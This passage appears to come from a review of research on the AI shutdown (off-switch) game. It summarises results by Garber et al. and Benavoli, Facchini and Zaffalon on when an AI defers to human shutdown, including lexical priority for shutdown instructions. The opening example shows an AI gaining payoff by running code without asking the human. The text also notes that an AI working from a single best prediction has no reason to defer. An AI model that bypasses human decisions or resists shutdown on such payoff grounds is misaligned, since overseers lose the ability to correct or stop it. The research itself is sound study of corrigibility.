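If the AI always waits, the human does best to allow the code only on version 2.0, which gives an average payoff of 1. If the AI instead runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern, the average payoff rises to 1.75. Bypassing the human is therefore best in half of all cases, even though both want the same thing and the human is perfectly rational.

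Garber and colleagues prove that the AI can always defer without loss if its observations add nothing to what the human knows. But in intermediate cases, giving the human more information or the AI less can make the AI defer less often. Operators therefore can't assume that keeping an AI ignorant will make it more willing to accept shutdown, even in this favorable setting.

### Gaps in the human's preferences and priority for instructions

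In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) study a version of the game in which a robot learns a human's preferences from the human's choices. They prove that if the human is fully rational, the robot always remains under human supervision. If the human sometimes makes mistakes, the robot has to model its uncertainty about what the human wants, because a robot that works from a single best prediction has no reason to defer.

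The preference gaps in this model belong to the human. Developers often train language models by asking people which of two answers is better, without letting them say they can't compare the two. Someone who can't compare them but has to choose may pick one answer today and the other tomorrow. The robot interprets this inconsistency as irrationality, which weakens its reason to defer. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that the robot must be able to represent incomplete preferences.

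For shutdown itself, they propose giving the instruction *lexical priority*. The robot first compares its options by whether they comply with the instruction, and considers task value only if the options tie. This makes its preferences *non-Archimedean*, meaning no amount of task value can make up for disobeying. If the operators ask the agent in the running example to shut down, it does so whether staying on is worth 0.55 or 0.85, and whatever it believes about the others. It also keeps running if they tell it to. Its gap affects its behavior only when the operators leave the choice to it.

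The robot still has to acquire this priority, and Benavoli and colleagues say it is hard to learn from data on people's preferences, because whether people want a shutdown depends on the instruction they have given. Strict priority also has a drawback when outcomes are uncertain, because an agent that ranks its options first by their probability of compliance will give up any amount of useful work to raise that probability from 99.98 to 99.99 percent.
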